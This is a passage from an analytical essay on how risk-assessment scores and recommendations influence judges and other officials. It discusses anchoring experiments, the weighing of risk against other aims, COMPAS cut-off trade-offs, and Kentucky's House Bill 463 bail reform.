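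In the experiment, human review did not cancel out the errors. Mistyping a date of birth or a conviction can change a score by several points, and much of that error will pass into the reviewer's own rating. Even if the reviewer behaves sensibly, this is a problem for anyone who defends risk scores by saying that a human makes the final decision.

The scores moved people's ratings a lot in one experiment but had little effect on their accuracy in the other, probably because the researchers measured different things. Accuracy depends on yes-or-no predictions, and a person can raise a rating from 4 to 5 without changing a "no" to a "yes". In a later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) measured both kinds of answer before and after people saw a score. People moved their risk estimates an average of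 37 percent of the way toward the score but changed only 10.2 percent of their yes-or-no predictions. Some of those changes were away from the tool's prediction, so agreement with the tool rose only from 61.7 to 65.4 percent.

### Judges, prosecutors and loaded dice

The strongest evidence that anchoring affects legal professionals comes from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006). The researchers gave German judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years of experience, the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. The file included a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and the researchers told participants plainly in the instructions that the number was random. Participants still chose longer sentences after the higher demand.

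Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so the researchers had another group, 52 junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, produce the number themselves. Each lawyer threw a pair of dice, loaded to give a 3 or a 9, and wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. Playing the judge, those who threw a 3 gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who threw a 9 gave about eight. The anchoring index was about 50 percent, although the number should have had no weight in the decision.

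When the researchers asked afterwards whether the dice had been relevant to the sentence, 21 percent of the junior lawyers said yes. Englich suggests that these lawyers may have realized by then that the number had influenced them.

In related experiments, sentences in a rape case moved toward numbers mentioned in a journalist's question or shouted by a heckler in the courtroom. Experienced judges were no less susceptible than junior lawyers, but they felt more certain about their sentences. If this is also true of risk scores, an appeal court can learn very little from a judge's confidence that the score made no difference.

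The dice experiment had only 52 participants, so its striking result could easily be exaggerated. Bystranowski and colleagues provide a broader check by combining 29 studies of legal decisions about amounts of money or lengths of sentences, with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

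People who saw a number differed from people who saw none by 0.58 on this measure, and people who saw a high number differed from those who saw a low one by 0.91. These figures are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Bystranowski and colleagues corrected for this and got 0.40 and 0.62, which are still substantial. Professionals were slightly less susceptible than other people (0.84 against 0.94 in comparisons of high and low numbers), but the difference could be due to chance. Legal training therefore seems to offer little protection, although these studies cover damages and punishment rather than estimates of risk.

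*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger review not limited to law, combines 2,601 results and finds a large overall effect, even after allowing for extensive publication bias. But the effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, when people had an incentive to be accurate, or when researchers tried to correct the bias. The finding about random numbers adds to the doubt about whether the dice result is typical. It offers less reassurance about risk scores, which are not random and which officials have reason to take seriously.

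Another finding that Englich cites has failed to replicate. Mussweiler and Englich reported in 2005 that numbers shown too briefly for people to notice still shifted their estimates of things like car prices. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* lists a 2021 paper by Röseler and colleagues, who closely repeated the experiment in two studies designed to detect even a modest effect and found none. This is a reason to be wary of claims that anchoring works entirely outside awareness, but it doesn't undermine the experiments in which people plainly saw the number.

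### When the guideline is miscalculated

Evidence from real courts is harder to interpret. Englich cites analyses of German and Spanish court files that found judges' sentences tracked prosecutors' requests. But prosecutors presumably ask for longer sentences in more serious cases, so judges and prosecutors might agree simply because they read the same file.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) got around this problem by studying errors. Sentencing guidelines recommend a punishment based on facts such as the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, and the people who calculate the recommendation sometimes make mistakes. Suppose that two offenders should both have a recommendation of 12 months, but an addition error raises one recommendation to 18. Nothing about the offender explains the extra six months, so if the judge gives that person a longer sentence, the number itself must have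 made the difference.

Fogliato and colleagues list this study among the evidence that anchoring affects judges, but the guideline's legal authority could also explain the result. In Pennsylvania, for example, the guidelines are advisory, but a judge who departs from the recommended range has to justify it in writing. A judge who doesn't notice the error may follow the wrong number out of respect for the guideline or to avoid writing a justification, without changing their own view of what the offender deserves.

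If judges defer to the guideline's authority, correcting the sum and telling the judge should solve the problem, but if they are anchored, the wrong number should still influence the sentence somewhat. Researchers could test this by comparing cases in which someone caught the error before sentencing with similar cases that had no error.

The same ambiguity affects risk scores that come with a recommendation, as in Kentucky after June 2011.

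### Estimating before seeing the score

An obvious remedy is to have officials write down their own estimate before they see the score. A Kentucky judge, for example, would hear the facts, name a number, and then hear the risk level. Some courtroom research supports this. In the shoplifting case, Englich and a colleague found that the prosecutor's demand had an anchoring effect when it came first, but not when it followed the defense's request for one month.

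Fogliato and colleagues tested whether a risk score anchors people less if they record their own estimate before seeing it. They built a tool from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania, and 531 Mechanical Turk participants predicted whether each of 40 offenders had been rearrested within three years. For the first 14, participants saw no score and learned after each prediction whether they were right. For the next 25, about half of the participants saw each offender's description and score together. The rest read the description and recorded an estimate, then saw the score and could revise their answer.

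People who saw the score at the start gave estimates that were 16.1 percentage points away from it on average, while the final estimates of people who had answered first were 13.3 points away. If seeing the score early gave it more influence, the first group should have ended up closer to it. The two groups' yes-or-no predictions were almost equally accurate, at 57.4 and 57.6 percent.

Fogliato and colleagues describe this as an absence of anchoring, meaning that they found no extra influence from seeing the score before forming an opinion. The score still influenced people. Before participants in the estimate-first group saw it, their estimates were 18.8 points away from it, further than those of people who saw it from the start.

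The researchers offer two possible reasons why answering first brought people closer to the score. People who had shown they could do the task themselves may have felt freer to accept advice, while those who saw the score immediately may have wanted to prove they weren't just copying it. Alternatively, people who answered first may have trusted the tool more because they could see how often it roughly agreed with them. The second reason is less convincing, because these people did not report more trust in the tool.

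Other evidence is mixed. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found in 2019 that people who recorded an answer first made better predictions. Together, these experiments suggest that writing down an estimate may sometimes improve accuracy, but officials should not count on it to make them more independent of the score.

But people who estimated the risk before seeing the score may have been more aware of its influence. They said they had revised their estimates in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent among those who saw the score at once. A written estimate also gives other people something to check. If the judge in Loomis had recorded his view of the risk before opening the COMPAS report, the appeal court could have compared it with what he said at sentencing.

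### What online participants can show about judges

Almost all of the direct evidence on risk scores and anchoring comes from people who are paid a few dollars to answer surveys and often work fast. In the Pennsylvania experiment, roughly 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed a check of whether they were reading the descriptions. Although the main results stayed the same when the researchers dropped the fastest answers, half of the assessments took ten seconds or less, which is shorter than even a hurried bail hearing.

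Vaccaro and Waldo expect judges to behave much like their participants, because earlier research found similar anchoring in experts and amateurs. In a 1987 experiment, a house's listing price influenced real estate agents' valuations almost as much as those of business students, with anchoring indexes of 41 percent for the agents and 48 percent for the students. The legal experiments had similar results, so it is reasonable to think that a number can influence a judge's estimate too.

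It is much less certain how strong that pull would be. Judges often have information that the tool lacks, while survey participants see only a few of the facts that went into the score. Judges may also overrate their own ability to predict, as Fogliato and colleagues suspect, and so give the score less weight. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment similarly discounted advice, and the admissions officers whose decisions hardly changed with the score they saw may have done so too. In addition, many judges hear only a risk level such as "moderate", which gives them no particular figure to adjust from, and anchoring research is mostly about numbers.

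The biggest gap is that survey participants predict whether someone will be rearrested, while a judge has to decide what to do with the person. In the Pennsylvania records, judges sent 68 percent of people charged with drug felonies to jail or prison, but only 21 percent of those charged with drug misdemeanors. The two groups had nearly the same rearrest rates, 47 and 45 percent. The seriousness of the charge mattered a great deal to these judges even where it was almost unrelated to risk, so a score could shift a judge's estimate by ten points and leave the sentence unchanged.

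## How a score gives risk more weight than other aims

A sentence depends on more than risk, as the Pennsylvania records show. It can therefore change while the judge's estimate of the risk stays the same, if the judge starts to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

### Estimating a risk and weighing it

In most public decisions that involve a prediction, a risk score covers only one of several considerations. Judges also aim to protect defendants' liberty when they set bail, and to give offenders what they deserve when they sentence them. Officials who run a government loan program for home repairs want the loans repaid, but the program exists to help people whom banks turn away, who are often more likely to default.

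In a hypothetical case, a judge estimates a 30 percent chance that a defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released. The judge counts either outcome as 100 points of harm, so the risk counts as 30 points. In jail, the defendant would lose a job and leave two children without a parent. The judge counts that harm as 40 points and therefore releases the defendant.

Now suppose that seeing a risk score leads the judge to give failure more weight, treating it as 150 points of harm. The estimate is still 30 percent, but the risk now counts for 45 points and the defendant stays in jail. If the score also corrects the judge's estimate to 28 percent, the risk counts for 42 points and the defendant still stays in jail. The judge then makes a harsher decision than before, despite having a better estimate and thinking the defendant is safer.

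Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves an official's estimate of risk without changing how much weight the official gives to risk. If the weight does change, a tool could predict better than judges do and still fail to improve their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also raise this possibility.

### Separating the estimate from the weight

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested the assumption directly, which earlier experiments could not do. In one earlier experiment with 83 law students, seeing a risk score led students to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. The students may have given risk more weight, or the score may only have changed their view of how risky each defendant was.

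To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how risky people think a defendant is. But asking people would draw their attention to risk, even if they saw no score. Green and Chen therefore had some participants estimate risks and others make decisions about the same cases. They used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for what the participants making decisions believed.

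The 2,140 participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. About half assessed defendants awaiting trial, and the rest assessed applicants for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, a quarter estimated risks for 40 people and the others made yes-or-no decisions about 30. Some in each group saw a risk score from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten, with no recommendation. The tools were about as accurate as those in use, with AUCs of 0.67 for defendants and 0.69 for loans.

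The loan results are more striking because the scores lowered people's estimates of risk without seeming to reduce refusals. People who saw the scores put the average risk of default at 24.3 percent, compared with 38.5 percent among those who didn't. The lower estimate was closer to the actual default rate of about 15 percent. Yet people refused 23.1 percent of applications with the scores and 22.1 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

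Green and Chen then fitted a curve to the decisions in each setting, which gives the chance of a harsh decision at any level of perceived risk:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
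| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

With loans, participants who saw a score were harsher at every level of risk. The bottom two rows matter little, because nearly all the estimates made with a score were below 46 percent. With defendants, participants who saw a score were more lenient when they thought the risk was low and harsher when they thought it was high. Their decisions about whom to detain depended more on risk, but the overall detention rate fell slightly, from 44.5 to 42.1 percent.

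Green and Chen also simulated what would have happened if the scores had changed only people's estimates of risk and not the weight they gave it. Loan refusals would have dropped from 22.2 to 14.9 percent. With the change in weight included, refusals rose to 23.2 percent, so the added weight on risk led to about 8 more refusals per 100 applicants.

### How firm the finding is

The method depends on the deciders having roughly the same beliefs about risk as the people who made estimates, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. Green and Chen paid everyone $3, but only the people making estimates could earn a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy, which gave them a better reason to follow the score. If the deciders gave it less attention, they may still have thought the loans were risky, and their refusals would not be evidence that they put more weight on risk.

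Green and Chen reply that the score lowered the estimated risk for 92 percent of the applicants, yet almost half of these applicants became more likely to be refused. They find it implausible that the same score would lower one group's estimates and raise another's. But if the deciders had mostly ignored the scores, chance alone would have raised about half of the refusal rates. A better reply is that refusal rates tended to fall more for applicants whose estimated risk fell more, so the deciders did respond to the scores somewhat. The change in weight may therefore be real but smaller than reported.

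The bail result has a different weakness. A score can make risk look more decisive by making people agree more about each defendant's risk, even if nobody has started to care more about risk. Suppose two people both detain anyone whose risk they put above 50 percent, and one puts a defendant at 40 percent while the other puts him at 70. The first releases him and the second detains him. If a score brings both estimates to 55 percent, both people detain him, although their average estimate and their rule have not changed.

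So the experiment shows that better estimates did not lead to the decisions one would expect from them. It gives weaker evidence about why, and its participants were online workers rather than judges or loan officers.

### Race and unequal responses to scores

In the bail setting, the simulated change in weight widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Detention fell for both groups, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. A wider gap is expected when risk counts for more and one group has higher measured risk. In the records on which the tool is based, 33 percent of released Black defendants and 26 percent of released white defendants had missed court or been rearrested. Policing patterns may account for part of that difference.

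A score can also widen the gap by changing the estimates themselves. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 online participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. Only some saw a risk score. When the score was higher than the average unaided estimate, people who saw it moved 68 percent of the way toward it for Black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. When it was lower, they moved about 60 percent of the way for both.

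The higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a gap of 1.2 points that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in how often people went above the score, which they did in 30 percent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 percent of those about white defendants.

Participants produced this second pattern by adding extra risk for prior arrests, prior convictions and missed court dates, which the score already included. All three were more common among the Black defendants. The defendant's race did not explain the pattern once Green and Chen took the rest of the profile into account.

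### Whether people notice

Participants in the earlier experiment could generally tell how strongly the score had influenced their predictions. People seem to be worse at noticing a change in what they care about. In the 2021 experiment, Green and Chen asked participants to divide 100 points among four aims that a judge should consider. People who had seen the scores gave an average of 29.9 points to preventing defendants from committing crimes and 26.7 to defendants' freedom, compared with 30.9 and 25.8 among people who had not. Neither difference was statistically significant. On a separate question, people who had seen the scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

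These questions asked what officials should do, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what participants thought they had done themselves. Still, the answers give reason to be cautious about relying on judges' own accounts of whether a score has changed their priorities, since a judge could sincerely describe one balance between safety and liberty but apply another.

### A poor defendant and a wealthier one

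The best evidence from actual judges comes from Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*. They gave each of 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a written case about a defendant convicted of a drug offense. The defendant was either a relatively poor casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school or a relatively affluent computer technician with a degree. One of the two versions for each man included risk assessment information, which was the same for both men.

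The judges could choose probation, jail or prison. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the chance that they chose jail or prison:

| | Poorer defendant | Wealthier defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The risk information changed which defendant the judges treated more leniently, from the laborer to the technician. The average of the two defendants' chances of a jail or prison sentence hardly changed, at about 53 percent with or without the information, so a court that tracked only its total number of such sentences would have concluded that the information made no difference.

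Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by a shift in judges' attention from blameworthiness to risk. A judge thinking about blame may see the laborer's poverty as part of the reason for his crime, and may see little excuse for the technician. If the judge is thinking about future crime instead, the same poverty may seem a sign that the laborer will offend again, and the technician's job and degree may seem signs that he won't.

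This explanation is plausible, but Skeem and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the result. They had tentatively expected the defendant's wealth to matter in the same way with or without risk information. They also suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to read an identical score as a higher risk for the laborer than for the technician. In that case, the score changed the judges' estimates of risk, and they may not have given risk any more weight than before. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody asked the judges how likely they thought each man was to reoffend.

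The researchers also warn that the effect may be smaller in a real courtroom. They deliberately wrote a borderline case, in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence, and judges normally see a fuller file and meet the defendant. The study used only one vignette, so the result may not hold for other crimes or for low-risk offenders, and it is weak evidence about how courts treat the poor.

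Evidence from bail suggests the opposite effect. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, compared defendants booked just before and just after a court adopted a risk score. With the score, judges released more people without money bail and detained fewer, and poor defendants seem to have accounted for most of the change. This is compatible with the experiment because money bail is already hard on people who can't pay, so a judge who thinks more about risk and less about money may well release more of them. At sentencing, a judge who focuses on risk may give less weight to a consideration that helped poorer defendants.

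Pruss (2021) argues in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* that when a court bases punishment on facts unrelated to past crimes, such as a person's age or income, it has already assumed that punishment is meant to prevent crime rather than to give people what they deserve. This claim goes too far if a judge uses the score only for a limited purpose, such as finding people who can safely stay out of prison. Judges can also resist the assumption, as Virginia judges did when they were lenient to young defendants with high scores. But Pruss is right that a court can adopt a view about the purpose of punishment without debating it.

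### The trade-off behind a COMPAS cut-off

Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025), in *Code is law*, argue that COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, contains a hidden judgment of this kind. They used the records of 5,759 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and set aside 1,440 of them as a test group. They then counted the mistakes a judge would make by jailing everyone at or above a given COMPAS score and releasing everyone else:

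| Jail everyone who scores at least | Jailed, but did not reoffend within two years | Released, and reoffended within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 577 | 73 |
| 7 | 239 | 275 |

A judge using COMPAS would make the fewest total mistakes by jailing only people who scored 9 or 10. Yet the COMPAS manual labels scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and scores of 8 or higher "high". Engel and colleagues conclude that the tool strongly favors potential victims over defendants and that judges have no way of knowing this.

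The numbers are useful, but the conclusion attributes too much of the imbalance to the software. Most of it comes from the imaginary judge's cut-off, which the manual leaves to the user, and from the fact that only 514 of the 1,440 people reoffended. The study involved no judges, so it shows what would happen if they followed the score rather than what they do.

Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 4 would jail 338 more people who would not have reoffended and 202 more who would have. A judge who prefers the lower cut-off is therefore accepting about 1.7 needless detentions for each additional person it stops from reoffending. Some people would accept that trade-off and others would find it outrageous, but a judge who hears "medium risk" doesn't know the trade-off exists.

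Maximizing accuracy would not avoid the problem, because it treats a needless detention and a new offense as equally bad. Engel and colleagues corrected the predictions to maximize accuracy. Judges who followed the corrected predictions would release 82 percent of the people who did not reoffend, but jail only 39 percent of those who did. The researchers don't claim that this is better. They argue that a legislature or court should choose the balance openly, and they are right about that even if COMPAS is less to blame than they suggest.

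### When the law makes risk the test

Much of this worry carries less weight in the many bail systems where risk is the only lawful reason to detain someone. Judges at this stage are not supposed to consider guilt or what the defendant deserves. Engel and colleagues cite the federal rule, which allows detention for dangerousness if no condition of release would reasonably assure the safety of other people and the community. If judges without scores are influenced by how repellent the charge sounds, a score that makes them concentrate on risk brings them closer to what the legislature asked for.

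The bail half of Green and Chen's experiment gives this reply some support. In their simulation, the change in weight lowered detention rates and raised the share of decisions that matched defendants' later behavior from 57.7 to 60.4 percent. Someone who thinks bail should depend on risk could reasonably count that as an improvement, despite the wider racial gap.

A law that makes risk the only reason for detention still has to set a threshold for how much risk is enough, and that threshold is how the law protects liberty. The federal rule requires clear and convincing evidence, and a judge must consider whether an alternative to jail would be enough. The kind of risk also matters. The score in the experiment combined rearrest with missed court dates. Missed dates were more common, and a text message reminder may be a better response to them than jail.

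The reply therefore applies to a judge who sorts defendants more strictly by risk, as participants did in the bail setting, but not to one who becomes harsher at every level of risk, as participants apparently did with loans. The harsher judge is applying a lower threshold than the one in the law. The reply is also weaker outside bail. In a survey that Palo Alto University quotes, eight in ten judges said that a sentence should reflect both blame and risk. A lending program for people whom banks refuse would defeat its purpose if its officers became as cautious as the banks.

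## How a recommendation changes the cost of being wrong

A recommendation to release a defendant can make a judge more lenient even if the judge learns nothing new about the defendant and cares just as much about public safety. The judge has less to lose if the release goes wrong, because a judge who followed official advice can share the blame with whoever wrote it.

### How much risk a judge will accept

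With the costs on one side and the chances on the other, Albright's rule is that the judge demands money bail when

c(d) ÷ c(m) < P(m) ÷ P(d)

As before, c(d) is the cost to the judge of a detention, and c(m) is the cost to the judge of a failed release (one that ends in a missed court date or a new arrest). P(m) is the chance that the release will fail, and P(d) is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail.

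Suppose that a failed release is 10 times as bad for the judge as a detention, and that half of the defendants who face money bail can't pay it. The judge then demands money whenever the risk of failure is above 1/10 × 1/2, or 5 percent. A defendant with an 8 percent risk has to pay or stay in jail.

Now suppose the state recommends releasing this defendant without money bail. If he misses court, the judge can point to the recommendation, so the cost of a failed release falls to 4. The judge still puts the defendant's risk at 8 percent, but the threshold rises to 12.5 percent, so the judge releases him. A recommendation to demand money bail would have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignored it would look reckless if the release failed.

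| Recommendation | Cost of a failed release | Judge demands money above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% |
| Release without money bail | 4 | 12.5% |
| Demand money bail | 20 | 2.5% |

In the last row, a defendant at 4 percent has to post bail, although the judge would have released him if there had been no recommendation.

A recommendation changes the outcome only for defendants whose risk falls between the old threshold and the new one. The judge releases a defendant at 1 percent in all three situations, and the outcome for one at 30 percent stays the same too. A recommendation could therefore change many decisions in a court whose judges see most defendants as borderline, but almost none in a court where they see few that way.

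Kentucky made no harsh recommendations, so Albright supports the part of the argument about them with a few public episodes. The Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. On the lenient side, New York City judges often said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. These episodes suggest that officials and their critics connect advice with blame, but they don't show how often officials decide a case on that basis.

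### House Bill 463

Kentucky's House Bill 463 allowed a large-scale test of the idea because it recommended release without money bail at risk levels that judges could already learn during the call. If recommendations matter only because they inform judges, a judge who already knew that a defendant was "moderate" had no reason to decide differently. If they make a failed release less damaging for the judge, judges should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

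Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions by district judges between March 2011 and June 2013, when the state used a single scoring formula. Another part of the law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. That could have changed the mix of defendants who reached a judge, so Albright excluded those offenses from both before and after the law.

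One of Albright's two comparisons uses high-risk defendants as a control group, because the law recommended nothing for them:

effect = (change among low- and moderate-risk defendants) − (change among high-risk defendants)

Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. That rate rose by about 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50 percent. Judges became more lenient at every score from 0 to 13. The rate rose 14.8 points from 60 percent at a score of 0, and 10.1 points at a score of 13, but from only 18 percent.

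This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path if the law had not passed. They did so in the months before June 2011, but the state had changed its scoring formula in March, which left less than three months in which to notice a difference between the groups.

The other comparison is limited to defendants near the cut-off between "moderate" (a score of 13) and "high" (a score of 14). After the law passed, being just below the cut-off raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 points. The recommendation accounts for only part of that increase, because defendants below the cut-off also had a milder label and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges released 16 percent of defendants with a score of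 14 without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

Judges overrode the recommendation often. They still demanded money from roughly half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants.

### Separating the recommendation from the label

Both estimates could be too high, because the law also required officers to include the risk level in the call. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing "low" or "moderate" for the first time, and the court records don't include the phone conversations. Albright therefore treats the raw figures as upper bounds on the effect of the recommendation.

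Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by looking at the lower cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6. The label changes there from "low" to "moderate", but the law recommended release on both sides. The gap in lenient decisions at that cut-off was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. If judges respond to a label the same way whenever they hear it, they had been using it in about 80 percent of the earlier cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

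That leaves 20 percent of cases in which the label was new. At the upper cut-off, the label "moderate" instead of "high" made a difference of at most 8.1 points, which is the earlier gap of 6.5 divided by 0.8. Since only a fifth of cases had a new label, it accounts for at most 1.6 points of the overall effect. The recommendation's own effect was therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent over the base of 16 percent.

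For every 100 people near the cut-off, judges released about 5 or 6 more without money bail. The real uncertainty is wider than this range because the calculation treats the estimated gaps as exact. The gaps from before the law are based on a small number of cases, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 could be due to chance.

For defendants near the cut-off, the correction lowered the effect from about 40 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. The 50 percent figure covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants, so it isn't directly comparable. Albright couldn't correct that figure, because doing so would require knowing how judges respond to hearing a label rather than no label at all.

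A simpler check is more persuasive. Albright picked out misdemeanor defendants with a score of 0, who made up 7 percent of cases. They had no pending charges, convictions or missed court dates, so judges could see that they were low risk without a label. Before the law, judges released 66 percent of them without money bail. After it, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants. The judges probably learned nothing new about these defendants from the recommendation.

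Kentucky judges had other information, including the charges and the police report, and the recommendation still changed what many of them did. Albright uses this result against a common defense of these tools, that a recommendation is only one of many pieces of information an official considers. The company behind an algorithm that helped decide which patients to refer for extra care gave a similar defense, about doctors, after researchers found racial bias in the algorithm.

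### Cover, obedience and habit

The results are strong evidence that a recommendation does more than give judges information. They are weaker evidence that judges became more lenient because they feared less blame, and Albright says only that the results are consistent with that explanation.

It is hard to tell whether a recommendation has changed the cost of a failed release or the cost of a detention, because in the model only the ratio of the two affects the decision. In the example, cutting the cost of a failed release from 10 to 4 raised the threshold from 5 to 12.5 percent, but raising the cost of a detention from 1 to 2.5 would have done the same. A judge who feels less exposed to criticism and a judge whom the legislature has persuaded to take detention more seriously will therefore make identical decisions. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes of recommendations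 "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could describe either judge.

Obedience to the law could also explain much of the change. The recommendation was part of a statute, and the legislature that passed it wanted fewer people in jail. A conscientious judge might follow it for that reason alone, without worrying about press coverage. The New York judges' remarks fit this explanation too, because a judge who says "the law made me do it" may be telling the truth rather than making an excuse.

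Habit and effort may also have played a part. Before the law, judges required money bail from about a third of the misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors at all. The model can explain this only if those judges thought a failed release would hurt them badly or a detention would hardly hurt them at all. It seems at least as likely that some of them required bail out of habit. The law then made release the default, and a judge who wanted something else had to give a reason. Giving one takes only a few words, but even that small effort may matter when the whole call lasts a few minutes.

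Each explanation predicts something different. If judges follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame, the recommendations should matter most when judges feel most exposed, such as before an election or after a notorious crime. There is some evidence that this exposure affects judges. Albright cites a 2023 paper in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail decisions were harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. If judges are saving effort, recommendations should matter most when they have many calls to get through. If they are obeying the law, neither the risk of blame nor the workload should make much difference, and advice from a research institute should influence them less than the same advice from a legislature.

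Why judges follow a recommendation also affects how long a reform is likely to last. If they follow it because it shields them from blame, its influence depends on the public accepting that excuse. When a released defendant commits a murder and the newspapers blame the judge anyway, other judges will learn that the recommendation doesn't protect them. If judges follow it out of obedience, its influence should survive the bad publicity.

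Research on miscalculated sentencing guidelines is the best other evidence that official advice has its own influence, but it has the same ambiguity. Albright also cites immigration detention, where releases fell by half after officials removed the release recommendation from a scoring tool, although the scores changed at the same time.

### A penalty for disagreeing

In Albright's account of Kentucky, following a recommendation protects a judge. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model an official who incurs a penalty for departing from a recommendation and turning out to be wrong.

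Their official chooses between a safe action, such as detaining a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing them. A needless detention costs c₁ and a failed release costs c₂. The official detains anyone whose risk is above

c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 4, the threshold is 20 percent. When the official releases someone against a recommendation to detain and the release fails, there is an extra cost, Δ, and the threshold becomes

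c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

With a penalty (Δ) of 5, the risk above which an official jails a defendant falls to 10 percent. An official who puts a defendant's risk at 15 percent would release him if there were no penalty, but with the penalty keeps him in jail.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two reasons why being wrong is worse for an official who went against a recommendation. The first is how other people react. A bad outcome can lead to an audit or a lawsuit, and a doctor who departed from standard advice will have more to explain than one who followed it. The second is that people tend to judge results against a reference point and to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. An official who treats the recommendation as the reference point will be especially bothered by a failure that following it would have prevented, even if nobody else finds out.

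The penalty is a problem because officials often have information that the algorithm lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with a simplified example in which the judge and the algorithm each receive one number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The defendant will fail if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above 0.5, and the judge sees this recommendation but not the algorithm's number.

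Suppose a judge's own number is 0.2. A recommendation to detain means the algorithm's number is between 0.5 and 1, and the defendant will fail only if it is at least 0.8. The chance of that is 40 percent. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold for detention is 50 percent and the judge should release the defendant. But if a failed release against the recommendation is three times as bad for the judge as usual, the threshold drops to 25 percent and the judge detains the defendant.

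Working this through for 640 defendants whom the algorithm recommends detaining gives these averages:

| Judge's situation | Failed releases | Needless detentions | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't see the recommendation | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Sees it, no penalty for departing | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Sees it, failed release costs three times as much | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The penalty prevents 30 failed releases but causes 50 needless detentions. The judge still does better with the recommendation than without it, but makes a quarter more mistakes than if they could disagree without penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings the penalty does so much harm that officials would decide better with no recommendation. The penalty tends to matter most in uncertain cases, because an official who is sure of the outcome isn't worried about making a mistake.

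This argument depends on the basic model's assumption that an official with no recommendation weighs the two mistakes as society would want, so any extra pull toward the recommendation is a distortion. That assumption is doubtful for bail. In Albright's model, the judge cares only about reputation and has a reason to demand money bail even without a recommendation, because a failed release looks like a mistake, while nobody can tell whether a detention was one. For that judge, a push toward release might be a correction. The Kentucky legislature evidently thought that judges were jailing too many people, and it changed their behavior without improving the predictions. Albright calls this "algorithmic social engineering", a phrase borrowed from Cowgill and Stevenson. Whether the result was good depends on whether the legislature weighed the two mistakes better than the judges did.

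Penalties for disagreement also explain the Kentucky results less well than cover or obedience does. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the penalty to be smaller for ignoring a lenient recommendation than a harsh one, because a judge who needlessly jails someone rarely faces criticism, even when the advice was to release. If so, Kentucky judges had little to fear from ignoring a lenient recommendation, yet their decisions changed a good deal. A harsh recommendation could influence judges more, since a judge who ignores it risks a penalty and can't use the recommendation as an excuse.

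### Withholding advice in close cases

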